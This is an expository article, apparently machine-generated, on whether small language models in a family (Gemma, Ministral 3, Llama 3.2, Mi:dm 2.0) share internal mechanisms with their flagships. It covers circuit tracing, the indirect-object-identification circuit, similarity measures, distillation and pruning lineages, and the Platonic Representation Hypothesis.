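# Whether small production models work internally like the flagships they share training with

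## What it means for a small model to be a faithful proxy

Developers of large language models usually release them in families, each with a flagship, which is the largest or most capable model, and one or more small models that run faster and cost less. The small models often share the flagship's training data and parts of its training recipe, and some learn directly from its outputs. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how the computations inside a network produce its behaviour, relies heavily on small models, although its questions mostly concern large ones. That reliance makes sense only if the small model is a *faithful proxy*, meaning that researchers can correctly predict the flagship's mechanism for a given behaviour from the mechanism they find in the small model.

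Researchers study small models largely because it is cheaper. Circuit tracing, a method that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues set out in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), requires training a second, more readable network for every model studied. For Google's openly available Gemma 2 models, they estimated that this would take about 210 hours on an H100 (a data-centre graphics processor) at 2 billion parameters and about 3,844 hours at 9 billion. The larger model is four and a half times the size but needs about eighteen times the computing time, partly because its estimate assumes more features and more training text. Interpreting the results takes more time. In March 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, put the human effort at a few hours per circuit, even for prompts of only tens of words. Software can now do part of this work. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) presents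 a pipeline that automatically labels and groups the parts of a graph, though it has been tested on only one model and 15 reference graphs so far. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a study of the small model Gemma-3-4b-it, human experts still derived the final circuit.

The other constraint is access, because the library in Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) works on open-weights models, whose parameters anyone can download, and many flagships are not open-weights. Anthropic has access to its own flagships, but Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, and they call it the company's "lightweight production model".

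### Circuits, features and attribution graphs

The standard example in this field is *indirect object identification* (IOI), in which a model is given a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out how GPT-2 small, a 12-layer transformer, does this. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers, the residual stream, at each token position. In each layer, 12 attention heads add information from other positions to that vector, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the information at each position and adds the result. The model then gives every possible next token a score, its logit, and converts the scores into probabilities.

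A *circuit* is the subset of a model's components, and the connections between them, that carries out a given task. For IOI, Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven classes. The circuit finds the names, discards any name that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains. Duplicate token heads, active at the second "John", attend to the first "John" and record its position. S-inhibition heads move this record to the end of the prompt, where it reduces the name mover heads' attention to both occurrences of "John". The name mover heads then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Previous token heads and induction heads together provide another way to detect the repetition. Negative name mover heads lower the output score of the name they attend to, perhaps as a hedge against confident mistakes. Backup name mover heads do not normally copy the right name to the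 output, but they do so once an experimenter disables the main name mover heads.

Heads are coarse units with many uses, and single neurons are often no easier to interpret, because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. A *feature* is a direction or unit in a model's activations that responds to an identifiable property of the input. Ameisen and colleagues distinguish input features, which are common in early layers and respond to particular tokens, from output features, which are common in late layers and promote particular next tokens. For the IOI sentence, we would look for one feature that responds to "Mary" and another that promotes "Mary" as the next word. Features are often narrower than such labels suggest. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve.

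Circuit tracing obtains features by building a *replacement model*, in which a trained substitute replaces the MLPs. Each feature in the substitute reads from the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Training minimises the squared error between the real and reconstructed MLP outputs, plus a penalty that keeps most features inactive at any moment. With the largest substitute trained for an 18-layer research model, the replacement model's top next token matched the original's on half of a varied set of prompts. To study a single prompt, the researchers add the remaining error back in and hold the attention patterns fixed, so that the outputs match exactly. The mechanisms may still differ, so the researchers check them by perturbing features in the original model. A claim about a flagship that rests on a small model's replacement model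 therefore relies on two proxies, the replacement model for the small model and the small model for the flagship.

An *attribution graph* shows, for one prompt, which features influenced which others and the output. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the leftover errors and the candidate outputs. The weight of an edge from a source s to a target t is

A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t)

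where a(s) is the activation of the source and w(s→t) is the strength of the linear connection between the two on that prompt. Raw graphs can have millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune them; their default settings remove about nine nodes in ten and give up about a fifth of the explained behaviour.

Fixed attention patterns seriously limit what attribution graphs can show about IOI. An attribution graph records what information moved between positions but not why a head attended where it did, and in GPT-2 small the decisive step is that the S-inhibition heads redirect the name movers' attention. The graph would probably show a path from the token "Mary" to the output "Mary" but omit this redirection. Ameisen and colleagues got a similar graph from Claude 3.5 Haiku on a prompt where a second "Aunt" should be followed by a second "Sally". Two models could have near-identical attribution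 graphs on such a task and still differ in how they choose the name.

### Four levels of agreement

"The small model works like the large one" can mean at least four things:

- *Same behaviour*: the models give the same answers to the same inputs.
- *Similar representations*: the models arrange the same inputs in similar ways in their activations, so that inputs that lie close together in one also lie close together in the other.
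- *Same algorithm*: the models go through the same intermediate steps, whichever components carry them out.
- *Same components in the same places*: matching heads or MLPs, at matching depths, carry out matching steps.

A hypothetical second model could complete every IOI prompt correctly, yet its activations at the last position might vary mostly with the sentence template, while those of GPT-2 small vary mostly with the names. Both models would contain enough information to choose "Mary", and their behaviour would agree, but their representations would have little similarity.

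Suppose instead that the representations are similar and that names, positions and repetitions are easy to read off in both models. The second model could still use a different rule, such as "output the name that differs from the most recent one". In the standard prompts the most recent name is always the repeated subject, so this rule always works, without any search for duplicates. Wang and colleagues used other prompts that separate the two rules by repeating the right answer as well. Between the trip to the store and the clause in which John hands over the milk, they inserted a sentence mentioning that "Mary had a good day". GPT-2 small ranked the wrong name above the right one on 23% of these prompts, against 0.4% in a control where the inserted sentence repeated the subject instead. A model using the most-recent-name rule would rank the right name higher in both cases.

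Whether two models share an algorithm also depends on how finely one describes it, so a claim that they do means little unless it states the level of detail. Wang and colleagues found that the S-inhibition heads of GPT-2 small transmit two signals, the identity of the repeated name and the position where it first appeared, and that position has the larger effect. A model that transmitted only the identity would match GPT-2 small on the three-step description (find, discard, output) but not on a description that included the signals these heads transmit.

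The same algorithm can also run on different components, even inside a single network. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the name mover heads of GPT-2 small at once, the logit difference between the two names fell by only 5%, because backup heads did the copying instead. There is even less reason to expect two different networks to use the same heads. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next larger model in the family, Wang and colleagues found a small set of heads that directly influence the output, as in GPT-2 small, but not all of them attended to the two names. They took this as a sign of more complex behaviour and did not trace the circuit.

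The four levels are not strictly ordered. Two models could run the same steps for IOI in a small part of their activations, while the rest, which serve everything else the models do, are quite different.

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five kinds of correspondence between components or circuits in different models. *Functional* correspondence means that they meet the same functional definition, wherever they sit. *Positional* correspondence means that they sit at similar depths, either absolute (layer 3 in both) or relative (halfway up both). *Relational* correspondence means that they have similar connections to other components. Induction heads, for example, work with previous token heads, so a matching head in another model should too. *Developmental* correspondence means that they emerge at similar points in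 training, and *configurational* correspondence means that they occupy similar regions of the space of weights or activations.

Agreement in algorithm, as used here, requires both functional and relational correspondence, because an algorithm consists of steps and the order in which one feeds the next. Agreement in components and places also requires positional correspondence, but not identical head numbers. Trott explains in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited* that a head's number within its layer is arbitrary, so retraining the same architecture from a new random start gives no reason to expect the same function at the same number. (A model that inherits its weights from a larger one is an exception, because a head in one can literally be the same head in the other.) Testing developmental correspondence requires checkpoints saved during training, which are unavailable for most models.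 Developmental correspondence can still be more regular than positional correspondence. In Trott's measurements on the Pythia models, a simple type of head was more consistent in when it appeared than in where.

Trott calls function the minimal standard and probably the only strictly necessary one. It is fairly demanding for a single attention head but can be weak for a whole circuit, because "the part of the network that produces the indirect object" describes any circuit that solves indirect object identification (IOI), whatever steps it uses.

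### Measures and their limits

*Logit difference* measures behaviour. It is the logit of the correct token minus the logit of a chosen incorrect one:

Δℓ = ℓ(correct) − ℓ(incorrect) = log( p(correct) / p(incorrect) )

A logit difference of zero means the model favors neither name, and a negative value means the wrong one scores higher. Wang and colleagues measured a mean of 3.56 for GPT-2 small over 100,000 IOI prompts, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1, and the right name beat the wrong one 99.3% of the time. This comparison excludes all other tokens. The right name's probability averaged only 49%, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model on IOI. The prompts and runs differ, but one would expect accuracy to be lower than 99.3%, since a model can rank "Mary" above "John" and still rank "the" above both. Two models with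 the same logit difference may therefore differ in how often they complete the sentence correctly, and the logit difference does not show how either model computes its answer.

*Ablation effect* measures how much the behaviour depends on a component. Haskins and Adams (2025), in *Distilled Circuits*, use the percentage change in logit difference after they disable the component:

effect = 100 · ( Δℓ(ablated) − Δℓ(base) ) / |Δℓ(base)|

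A value of −50% means that the logit difference fell by half. The result depends on what replaces the missing activation. Wang and colleagues found that setting it to zero gave noisy results, so they replaced it with its average over sentences with the same grammar and three unrelated names. This removes information about who is who but preserves the fact that a name belongs there. A small effect does not prove that a component is idle, as the backup heads show. If the effect is large, the component matters, but we still don't know what it computes.

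*Activation patching* copies an activation from one run of a model into another. The usual design has a clean prompt and a corrupted one in which the relevant information is missing or altered. The experimenter inserts one clean activation into the corrupted run and measures how much of the behaviour returns:

recovery = ( Δℓ(patched) − Δℓ(corrupted) ) / ( Δℓ(clean) − Δℓ(corrupted) )

A value near 1 means that the patched activation carries enough information to restore the answer. By itself, this shows where the information is but not how the model uses it, though carefully chosen corrupted prompts can reveal more about the algorithm. Wang and colleagues patched the outputs of the duplicate token and induction heads from sentences with an altered position signal, and the logit difference fell by at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads themselves. Patching from sentences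 with other names in the same positions produced less than 8% of that drop. This is evidence that these heads pass on a position, much like a pointer, rather than a name.

*Circuit faithfulness* measures whether a proposed circuit suffices for the task. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, define it as

f = ( m(C) − m(∅) ) / ( m(M) − m(∅) )

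where m is a performance measure such as logit difference, m(M) is the score of the intact model, m(C) the score with only the circuit left intact, and m(∅) the score with everything corrupted. Wang and colleagues used a simpler version without the corrupted baseline. Their circuit fell short of the full model by 0.46 out of 3.56, so it kept 87% of the performance. A high value does not mean that the circuit is complete. A cruder circuit without the backup and negative heads came even closer to the full model's score, but behaved quite differently from the model once the researchers removed further parts from both. The full circuit had gaps as well: a deliberate search for awkward sets of heads to remove opened up differences of as much as 3.09 between circuit and model. And since faithfulness compares a circuit with the model that contains it, two models can each have a circuit that scores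 0.9 without any resemblance between the two circuits.

*Linear CKA* (centered kernel alignment) measures similarity of representations. One runs n inputs through both models and collects the activations of one layer from each, in a matrix X for one model and Y for the other, with one row per input. After subtracting the mean of every column,

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖ )

where ‖ · ‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1. Because the formula compares how the inputs relate to one another, the two layers may have different widths, and rotating or uniformly rescaling the activations changes nothing. That makes it convenient for models of different sizes. But the directions with the most variance dominate the score, so two layers can score high while they differ in the small component that distinguishes "Mary" from "John". CKA also involves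 no intervention, so it cannot tell whether a model uses the information it represents. With few inputs and wide layers the score runs high even for unrelated activations, and a value such as 0.8 is hard to read without a baseline, for instance from untrained networks.

### What a small model can inherit

A small model trained from scratch on the flagship's data has only the data and the recipe in common with it. Distillation adds a teacher. In *logit distillation* the student learns to match the teacher's whole probability distribution over next tokens. In the usual form, which Haskins and Adams describe, the logits z of both models first pass through a softmax with a temperature T:

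p(i) = exp( z(i)/T ) / Σⱼ exp( z(j)/T )

At T = 1 these are the ordinary probabilities. Higher temperatures flatten the distribution, so that differences among unlikely tokens count for more. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from teacher to student, averaged over the training inputs x:

L = Eₓ [ Σᵢ p_teacher(i) · log( p_teacher(i) / p_student(i) ) ]

The distillation loss is zero when the student's and teacher's output distributions match. On an indirect object identification (IOI) prompt, a student of GPT-2 small would learn from the probabilities GPT-2 small assigns to "Mary", "John", and every continuation that isn't a name.

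In *text distillation*, the student trains on text generated by the teacher. This text contains only the token selected at each position, not the probabilities of the alternatives. The method doesn't require access to the teacher's logits or a shared vocabulary. In *pruning*, a developer removes layers, heads or neurons from the large model and keeps the remaining weights, usually with more training afterwards to recover lost performance. Of the three methods, only pruning directly reuses parts of the large model. The logit distillation loss contains no term for the teacher's heads or activations, so any mechanism that produces the right probabilities satisfies it equally well.

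### Two expectations and two kinds of failure

Models in a family might be expected to share mechanisms, because they learn from the same text with the same objective and some solutions are useful for that objective. The usual example is induction heads, which look up what followed a token the last time it appeared. This helps any network that predicts the next token, and researchers have found such heads in models of many sizes. Shao and colleagues cite a growing number of results in which algorithms persist across scale while the components that implement them vary. Trott also points to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a conjecture that larger models trained on more data converge on similar representations, and infers that such models might converge on similar mechanisms too. This only partly supports using small models as proxies, because the predicted convergence is strongest among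 large models.

A small model may instead work differently from its flagship because it has less capacity. GPT-2 small detects a repeated name by two routes and has eight backup heads. A network with fewer heads may have room for only one route and no backups, or may learn a simpler rule that works on most of its training text. Distillation from a larger teacher model does not necessarily prevent this. Haskins and Adams review earlier work in which distilled students relied on spurious correlations that their teachers did not use. They also describe students that had trouble matching the teacher's distribution even when they had enough capacity, because the objective is hard to optimise.

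Limited capacity can make a small model a poor proxy in two ways. First, the model may be unable to do the task, so it has no working circuit to study. This is easy to notice because the logit difference is near zero or negative, so a researcher who checks will lose time but won't draw a false conclusion. Second, the model may do the task by a different mechanism than the flagship. Its answers then look right and its circuit may pass every test of faithfulness, so the error appears only when someone applies the explanation to the flagship.

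Detecting that second failure properly requires interventions on the flagship, which the proxy was supposed to make unnecessary. A partial check takes less work when the small model's mechanism implies a characteristic mistake. The circuit in GPT-2 small, for example, implies that the model should do poorly on sentences that repeat both names. Anyone who can obtain a larger model's token probabilities can test it on those sentences without examining its internals. If the larger model does well, it either uses a different rule or has something in addition to the duplicate search. If it makes the same mistakes, that is some evidence for a shared mechanism, though other rules could also produce them.

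## What small production models share with their flagships

How well a small model can stand in for its flagship depends partly on what the developer passed from one to the other. Belonging to the same family doesn't show what was passed on, because some small models learned from an earlier teacher model with a different name. The best evidence of what a family's models have in common comes from technical reports, in which several developers describe their training recipes.

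### From shared data to shared weights

Shared training data is the weakest tie between a small model and its flagship. The developer collects one body of text and trains each size on it, starting from random weights. In practice, the sizes rarely train on the same amount. *Gemma 2* (2024) reports that the Gemma Team at Google DeepMind trained its 27-billion-parameter model on 13 trillion tokens and its 2-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion. Even if both runs used the same mixture, the small model trained on less than a sixth as much text.

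Models can also share a post-training recipe, the steps that turn a text predictor into an assistant. Models with the same recipe can still train on different examples, because some steps use the model's own answers. *Ministral 3* (Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) describes one such step for Mistral AI's small models. The model writes two answers to a prompt, a separate reward model ranks them, and training moves the model towards the higher-ranked one. Two models of different sizes will write different answers to the same prompts, so they learn from different comparisons.

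Text distillation trains a small model on text written by a larger teacher model. DeepSeek, for example, made its DeepSeek-R1 distilled models by fine-tuning existing Qwen and Llama models on text written by its larger model. Within a family, larger models often teach smaller ones during post-training. A larger teacher wrote most of the example responses for Gemma 2, and the Gemma Team also trained each student to match the teacher's probabilities on text the student had written. Alibaba also used larger Qwen3 models to teach smaller ones during post-training, a method it calls strong-to-weak distillation.

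A developer who has the teacher's logits can also train on them throughout pretraining, starting from either random weights or a network pruned from a larger model. Among the documented recipes, pruning followed by logit distillation creates the closest tie between small and large models, because the small model inherits some of the larger model's computation and is trained to match the teacher's output.

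The phrase "trained from scratch" can mean different things. In *Gemma 2* it means training without a teacher. Elsewhere it may only mean that the weights were random at the start, so the model could still have learned from another model's probabilities.

### Gemma: learning from a teacher's probabilities

In the Gemma 2 family, the 27B model learned by ordinary next-token prediction, while the 9B model (trained on 8 trillion tokens) and the 2B model learned to match a teacher's probabilities by minimising the cross-entropy between teacher and student. This is equivalent to minimising the Kullback–Leibler loss, because the two differ only by the entropy of the teacher's distribution, which the student cannot change.

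The Gemma Team tested how much distillation helps by training a 2B model on 500 billion tokens with and without a 7B teacher. Its average score on three benchmarks was 67.7 with the teacher and 60.3 without. They chose a 7B teacher to keep the size ratio close to that of their "target distillation from 27B to 9B". This wording suggests that the 27B model taught the released 9B model, but they describe the teacher used in the actual training only as "a large language model". They don't identify the released 2B model's teacher either.

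Ameisen and colleagues estimated how much compute circuit tracing would take for the 2B and 9B models. Both models were trained to match another model's probabilities, so any mechanism that tracing finds in both may be a result of that training. The 27B model learned from the text itself, so it would have to be tested separately.

According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Google DeepMind trained all four sizes of the next generation by distillation, including the largest: 1B on 2 trillion tokens, 4B on 4 trillion, 12B on 12 trillion and 27B on 14 trillion. The small models may therefore share an outside teacher with the flagship instead of being its students, but the report's description of the distillation step doesn't name a teacher or specify whether all four sizes had the same one.

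Gemma 3 also used a reduced form of logit distillation. The vocabulary has about 262,000 entries, and storing a probability for each of them at every position would take a great deal of space. The Gemma Team instead sampled 256 tokens per position, favouring those to which the teacher gave high probability. With S as the sampled set and P_T as the teacher's probabilities, the target becomes

p̃(x) = P_T(x) / Σ_{y∈S} P_T(y) for x in S, and 0 otherwise

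On an indirect object identification (IOI) prompt, the sample would almost certainly include "Mary" and probably "John", but would leave out nearly all of the vocabulary. So the student learns how the teacher divides probability among plausible continuations, but very little about how it ranks implausible ones.

In post-training, Gemma 3 models learned from a "large IT teacher" (instruction-tuned) and then went through reinforcement learning with rewards for things such as correct mathematics and code that runs. For the newest generation, the pre-training section of the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a method similar to Gemma 3's but does not mention a teacher or give token counts. This suggests distillation, though the section does not state it.

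### Ministral 3, step by step

Mistral AI's Ministral 3 models, with 14, 8 and 3 billion parameters, have a more direct connection to a larger model. Liu and colleagues made them from Mistral Small 3.1, which has 24 billion parameters, by a procedure they call *cascade distillation*:

1. Prune Mistral Small 3.1 to 14 billion parameters.
2. Train the pruned model to match the logits of Mistral Small 3.1, on text in windows of up to 16,384 tokens.
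3. Train one copy of the result further, with windows of up to 262,144 tokens and the same teacher. This copy becomes the released 14B base model.
4. Prune another copy, from before the long-window training, to 8 billion parameters. Repeat steps 2 and 3, and then do the same again for 3 billion.

The released 14B and 8B models both branch off from an unreleased intermediate model, so the 14B model is not quite the parent of the 8B. It isn't the teacher either, since Mistral Small 3.1 teaches all three sizes. The loss measures only the divergence from the teacher's probabilities, with no separate term for the actual next token. Liu and colleagues report training on 1 to 3 trillion tokens, compared with 36 trillion for Qwen3 and 15 trillion for Llama 3. This comparison makes the method look slightly more efficient than it is, because the inherited weights already reflect the training of the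 24B model.

Pruning determines which components the models share. It reduces the network along three dimensions, starting by removing whole layers. For each layer, Liu and colleagues compute the average ratio of its output size to its input size, and they keep the layers with the highest ratios. The 14B, 8B and 3B models have 40, 34 and 26 layers, respectively.

The next step narrows the residual stream. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which the activations vary most, and a single rotation, applied across the whole network, aligns the stream with these directions so that those with the least variation can be removed. The three models' residual streams are 5,120, 4,096 and 3,072 dimensions wide.

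The last cut removes neurons from the MLPs. Each neuron j multiplies two quantities computed from the input x, and its importance is the average size of the product over a large batch of text:

importance(j) = mean over x of | SiLU(W₁x)ⱼ · (W₃x)ⱼ |

Here W₁ and W₃ are weight matrices and SiLU is a smooth function that suppresses negative values. The neurons with the highest scores stay.

None of these cuts removes individual attention heads, and all three models have 32 query heads per layer. Each head in the 3B model therefore begins as a particular head of the larger one, minus whatever part of its input and output the narrower residual stream can no longer carry. This would give a researcher tracing a circuit like the one in GPT-2 small, with its name movers and S-inhibition heads, a short list of places to look. The heads may no longer serve the same function, however, because further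 training follows, on up to trillions of tokens. The layer numbers also don't match, and Liu and colleagues do not list which layers they removed.

Principal component analysis, like CKA, gives more weight to high-variance directions, so using it to cut a model's width may remove a low-variance direction that the mechanism for one task depends on. Later training can rebuild a lost mechanism, but not necessarily in the same form.

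The scores of the Ministral base models give some reason for caution about even the first level of agreement, same behaviour. On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, Mistral Small 3.1 scores 79.3 and the three smaller models score 74.9, 68.1 and 59.2, as expected when networks shrink. But on the MATH benchmark, all three smaller models beat Mistral Small 3.1, scoring 67.6, 62.6 and 60.1 against its 55.8. The version of the teacher likely contributed to the higher MATH scores. In a test on the 3B model, Liu and colleagues found that an instruction-tuned Mistral Small 3.1 was a better teacher for mathematics than the base version, though they do not say which version taught the released models. Whatever the cause, a researcher who studies arithmetic in Ministral 3 3B may be studying something that the later training strengthened or added.

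Post-training adds more teachers. The instruction-following variants are trained on the logits of Mistral Medium 3, a stronger model, before the preference step described above. The reasoning variants start again from the pretrained models and are trained on written-out reasoning, then with reinforcement learning, then on preferences. At 3B, ordinary fine-tuning on that reasoning produced a model that repeated itself and sometimes never stopped, so Liu and colleagues used the logits of another model, Magistral Small 1.2, for that size only. The name "Ministral 3 3B" can therefore refer to any of three models with different teachers.

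Mistral AI released the Ministral 3 models together with a flagship, Mistral Large 3, which has 675 billion parameters. Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025) presents the flagship as part of the same generation and describes it as trained from scratch. The Ministral recipe does not use Mistral Large 3 as a parent or a teacher. A researcher using Ministral 3 8B to study Mistral Large 3 could rely only on their shared developer and release name, because no inheritance between the two is documented. Mistral Small 3.1 is a better-supported comparison for Ministral 3 8B.

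A developer may have technical reasons not to use its flagship as the teacher for a small model, because its best model is not necessarily the best teacher. When Liu and colleagues tried Mistral Medium 3 as the pretraining teacher of the 14B model, the result was worse than with the smaller Mistral Small 3.1. They describe this as a capacity gap between student and teacher. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* suggests a different explanation, based on the regularising effect of a worse teacher, which keeps the student from fitting its data too closely. Small teachers tend to win, it suggests, in experiments where this effect outweighs the benefit of a better teacher.

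### Llama 3.2 and Mi:dm 2.0

Meta used the same methods in a simpler order to make the two smallest Llama 3.2 models. Meta's *Llama 3.2* (2024) describes pruning Llama 3.1 8B in a single pass to get models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, then training them with logits from both Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B as targets. Meta's model card, in a copy hosted by NVIDIA, lists up to 9 trillion training tokens and 916,000 GPU-hours, including 86,000 spent generating those logits.

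The flagship of that generation, Llama 3.1 405B, supplied neither the weights nor the logits. Meta had trained the 8B, 70B and 405B models separately, so the 1B model is connected to the flagship through the 8B and 70B models, which belong to the flagship's generation and presumably share much of its data. Studying the 1B model may teach us something about Llama 3.1 8B, because the 1B model inherited weights from it. How much we can learn about the 405B model also depends on how similar the 8B and 405B models are, and neither inherited weights from the other.

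A small model that inherits weights from a larger one may still be unable to do a task the larger one can. On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, the base versions of Llama 3.2 1B and 3B score 32.8% and 69.1%, compared with 79.7% for Llama 3.1 8B. Guessing among four options would score about 25%, so the 1B model has little working mechanism to trace on questions of this kind.

Unlike the small Llama 3.2 models, whose weights Meta cut down and retrained, the 11B and 90B vision models in the same release contain complete Llama 3.1 text models. Meta added image components to these pretrained models and left the language-model weights unchanged while training the components.

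Mi:dm 2.0 Mini, the small model in a Korean-centred bilingual family, was made from the larger Base model. *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026) describes pruning Base to an intermediate model half its size, which then learns from Base. A further round of pruning and distillation produces Mini, with the intermediate model and Base as its teachers in turn. In an earlier test at 1.8 billion parameters, a pruned and distilled model beat one trained from scratch on most benchmarks, using roughly a quarter of the compute. Such savings give other developers a reason to build small models from large ones, but they aren't evidence that any particular developer did.

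### Differences that remain inside a family

A small model with a documented teacher can still differ greatly from its flagship in architecture. The 2B, 9B and 27B Gemma 2 models have 26, 42 and 46 layers, with 8, 16 and 32 attention heads per layer. The midpoint is layer 13 in the smallest model and layer 23 in the largest, and no head in one has a natural counterpart in the other. Any internal similarity between them would therefore have to be in the algorithms they use.

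Gemma 4 is more varied. Four of its members are dense, so every token passes through all of each layer's MLP. The fifth is a *mixture-of-experts* model. Each of its layers has many alternative MLPs and sends a token through only a few, so about 3.8 billion of the 26 billion parameters are active at a time. Dense models have no step equivalent to choosing experts.

Attention also differs. A transformer's attention head compares the current position with the *keys* of earlier positions, then copies information from their *values*. According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report*, the 12B, 26B and 31B models use the same vectors as keys and values in the layers that can attend to the whole text, while the two smallest models keep them separate in those layers. A small model could therefore mark a position with one vector and pass on its content with another, whereas the flagship has to use a single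 vector for both.

The pretraining data also differ. They included audio for three of the five Gemma 4 models, including the two smallest, but not for the 31B flagship.

Reinforcement learning can widen the gaps because the same procedure may affect each size differently. When Liu and colleagues applied preference training to their reasoning models, the 14B and 8B versions improved considerably on public tests of conversation. The 3B version did not, though it did better in the company's own human evaluations. Researchers comparing mechanisms within a family might do better to start with the base models, which have fewer of these differences.

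### Closed models

Documented model families show why prices and scores can't establish the lineage of models without a published recipe. The documented teachers of Ministral 3 8B were models other than Mistral Large 3, although the two models' same-day release and difference in price could lead people to assume that the large one taught the small one. At launch, Mistral AI charged $0.15 per million input tokens for Ministral 3 8B and $0.50 for Mistral Large 3.

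Similar scores are no better as evidence of how models work internally. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* includes a leaderboard, based on people's blind comparisons of answers, that puts Gemma 3 27B at 1338, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Max at 1336 and OpenAI's o1-preview at 1335. The three models come from different companies, and their nearly equal scores don't show how each company achieved them.

*Gemma 2* mentions that Google also used distillation for Gemini 1.5, a family of closed models whose smaller, faster members are called Flash. It does not specify which models were distilled from which, so the remark alone cannot establish the lineage of a particular Flash model.

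Lindsey and colleagues describe Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku as a "lightweight production model", which gives its place in the product range. The description would fit a model trained separately on shared data just as well as one pruned from a larger Claude. OpenAI's names have the same limitation. "o1-mini" suggests some relation to o1, but we cannot tell from the name whether the two share data, a teacher or weights. Without a statement from the developer, we should treat the lineage of such a model as unknown, and it would take experiments to show that its circuits match the flagship's.

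### Families by type of lineage

The table runs from the loosest documented tie to the closest. "Teacher" refers to pretraining unless the entry specifies otherwise.

| Type of lineage | Models | Starting weights | Teacher | Pretraining tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate training within one generation | Llama 3.1 8B, 70B, 405B | Random | None in pretraining | About 15 trillion |
| Teaching in post-training | Smaller Qwen3 models | Own pretraining | Larger Qwen3 models, in post-training | 36 trillion |
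| Teacher's text | DeepSeek-R1 distilled models | Existing Qwen and Llama models | DeepSeek-R1, in fine-tuning | Those of the existing models |
| Teacher's probabilities, no reported inheritance of weights | Gemma 2 2B, 9B | Fresh | A larger model; probably Gemma 2 27B for the 9B | 2 and 8 trillion |
| Teacher's probabilities, no reported inheritance of weights | Gemma 3 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | Fresh | Unnamed | 2, 4, 12 and 14 trillion |
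| Probably as Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 | Fresh for the 12B | Unnamed | Not given with the method |
| Pruned weights and teacher's probabilities | Llama 3.2 1B, 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B and 70B | Up to 9 trillion |
| Pruned weights and teacher's probabilities | Ministral 3 14B, 8B, 3B | Mistral Small 3.1, in successive cuts | Mistral Small 3.1 | 1 to 3 trillion |
| Pruned weights and teacher's probabilities | Mi:dm 2.0 Mini | Mi:dm 2.0 Base, through a half-size model | Mi:dm 2.0 Base and the half-size model | – |

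## Unrelated models: similarity without shared training

Two models from different companies can be similar internally even though they share no teacher or weights. Similarity within a family is therefore evidence of lineage only where it exceeds the similarity between unrelated models. If Gemma 2 2B had a CKA of 0.85 with both Gemma 2 27B and another company's model of about the same size as the 27B, the score would give us no reason to think that the family connection mattered. Most developers train on overlapping web text, so "unrelated" is a matter of degree. Here it means that the developers report no common training set, teacher or weights.

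### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The best-known account of why unrelated models might be similar comes from Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They conjecture that networks with different data and objectives are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality", and that larger scale drives the convergence. They give three reasons. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. Larger models can express more functions, so they are more likely to reach the best representation, if there is one. Networks also tend towards simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues expect this tendency to grow with size.

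They also give a mathematical argument for an idealised world of discrete events. It concerns contrastive learners, networks that learn to tell observations that occur close together from random pairs. Such a network ends up with vectors f whose inner products satisfy

⟨f(a), f(b)⟩ = log( P(a | b) / P(a) ) + c

The logarithm is the pointwise mutual information of a and b, which measures how much more often they occur together than chance would predict. If pictures and captions both recorded every event without losing information, these probabilities would be the same for both, and a picture network and a caption network would learn the same inner products. But real captions leave out most of what a picture contains, and most language models learn by predicting tokens rather than by the training this argument assumes. Even in the idealised case, the argument determines only how the vectors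 are arranged, so two networks could still compute them by different steps.

For evidence, Huh and colleagues mostly used the overlap between nearest neighbours. For each of n inputs, one finds the k inputs closest to it in model A and the k closest in model B, then counts how many appear in both sets:

mKNN = (1/n) · Σᵢ | Nₖᴬ(i) ∩ Nₖᴮ(i) | / k

Huh and colleagues found that, among 78 vision models, those that solved more of a benchmark's tasks were more similar to each other. They also compared vision models with language models, using about a thousand Wikipedia images and their captions. Language models that predicted text better agreed more with vision models about which items were close together. The highest agreement was 0.16, meaning that the two models shared an average of 16% of each item's 10 nearest neighbors. That is well above the 0.01 or so expected by chance but far below the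 maximum of 1. They leave open whether this score counts as strong alignment.

Huh and colleagues expect small models to converge less, and they grant that a model with a million parameters might represent a dog quite differently from one with a billion.

### Whether the trend survives correction

Some of the apparent convergence may come from the measures. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify two ways in which larger models get higher scores without being more alike. One is width. Suppose two layers have widths d₁ and d₂ and their activations are independent random noise with unit variance. The squared size of the covariance between them, which is the main ingredient of CKA, still averages

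d₁ · d₂ / (n − 1)

CKA divides by the size of each layer's activations, and the score expected by chance then grows roughly with layer width divided by the number of inputs. The chance score for nearest-neighbour overlap doesn't depend on width. It is k/(n − 1), where k is the number of neighbours compared and n is the number of inputs.

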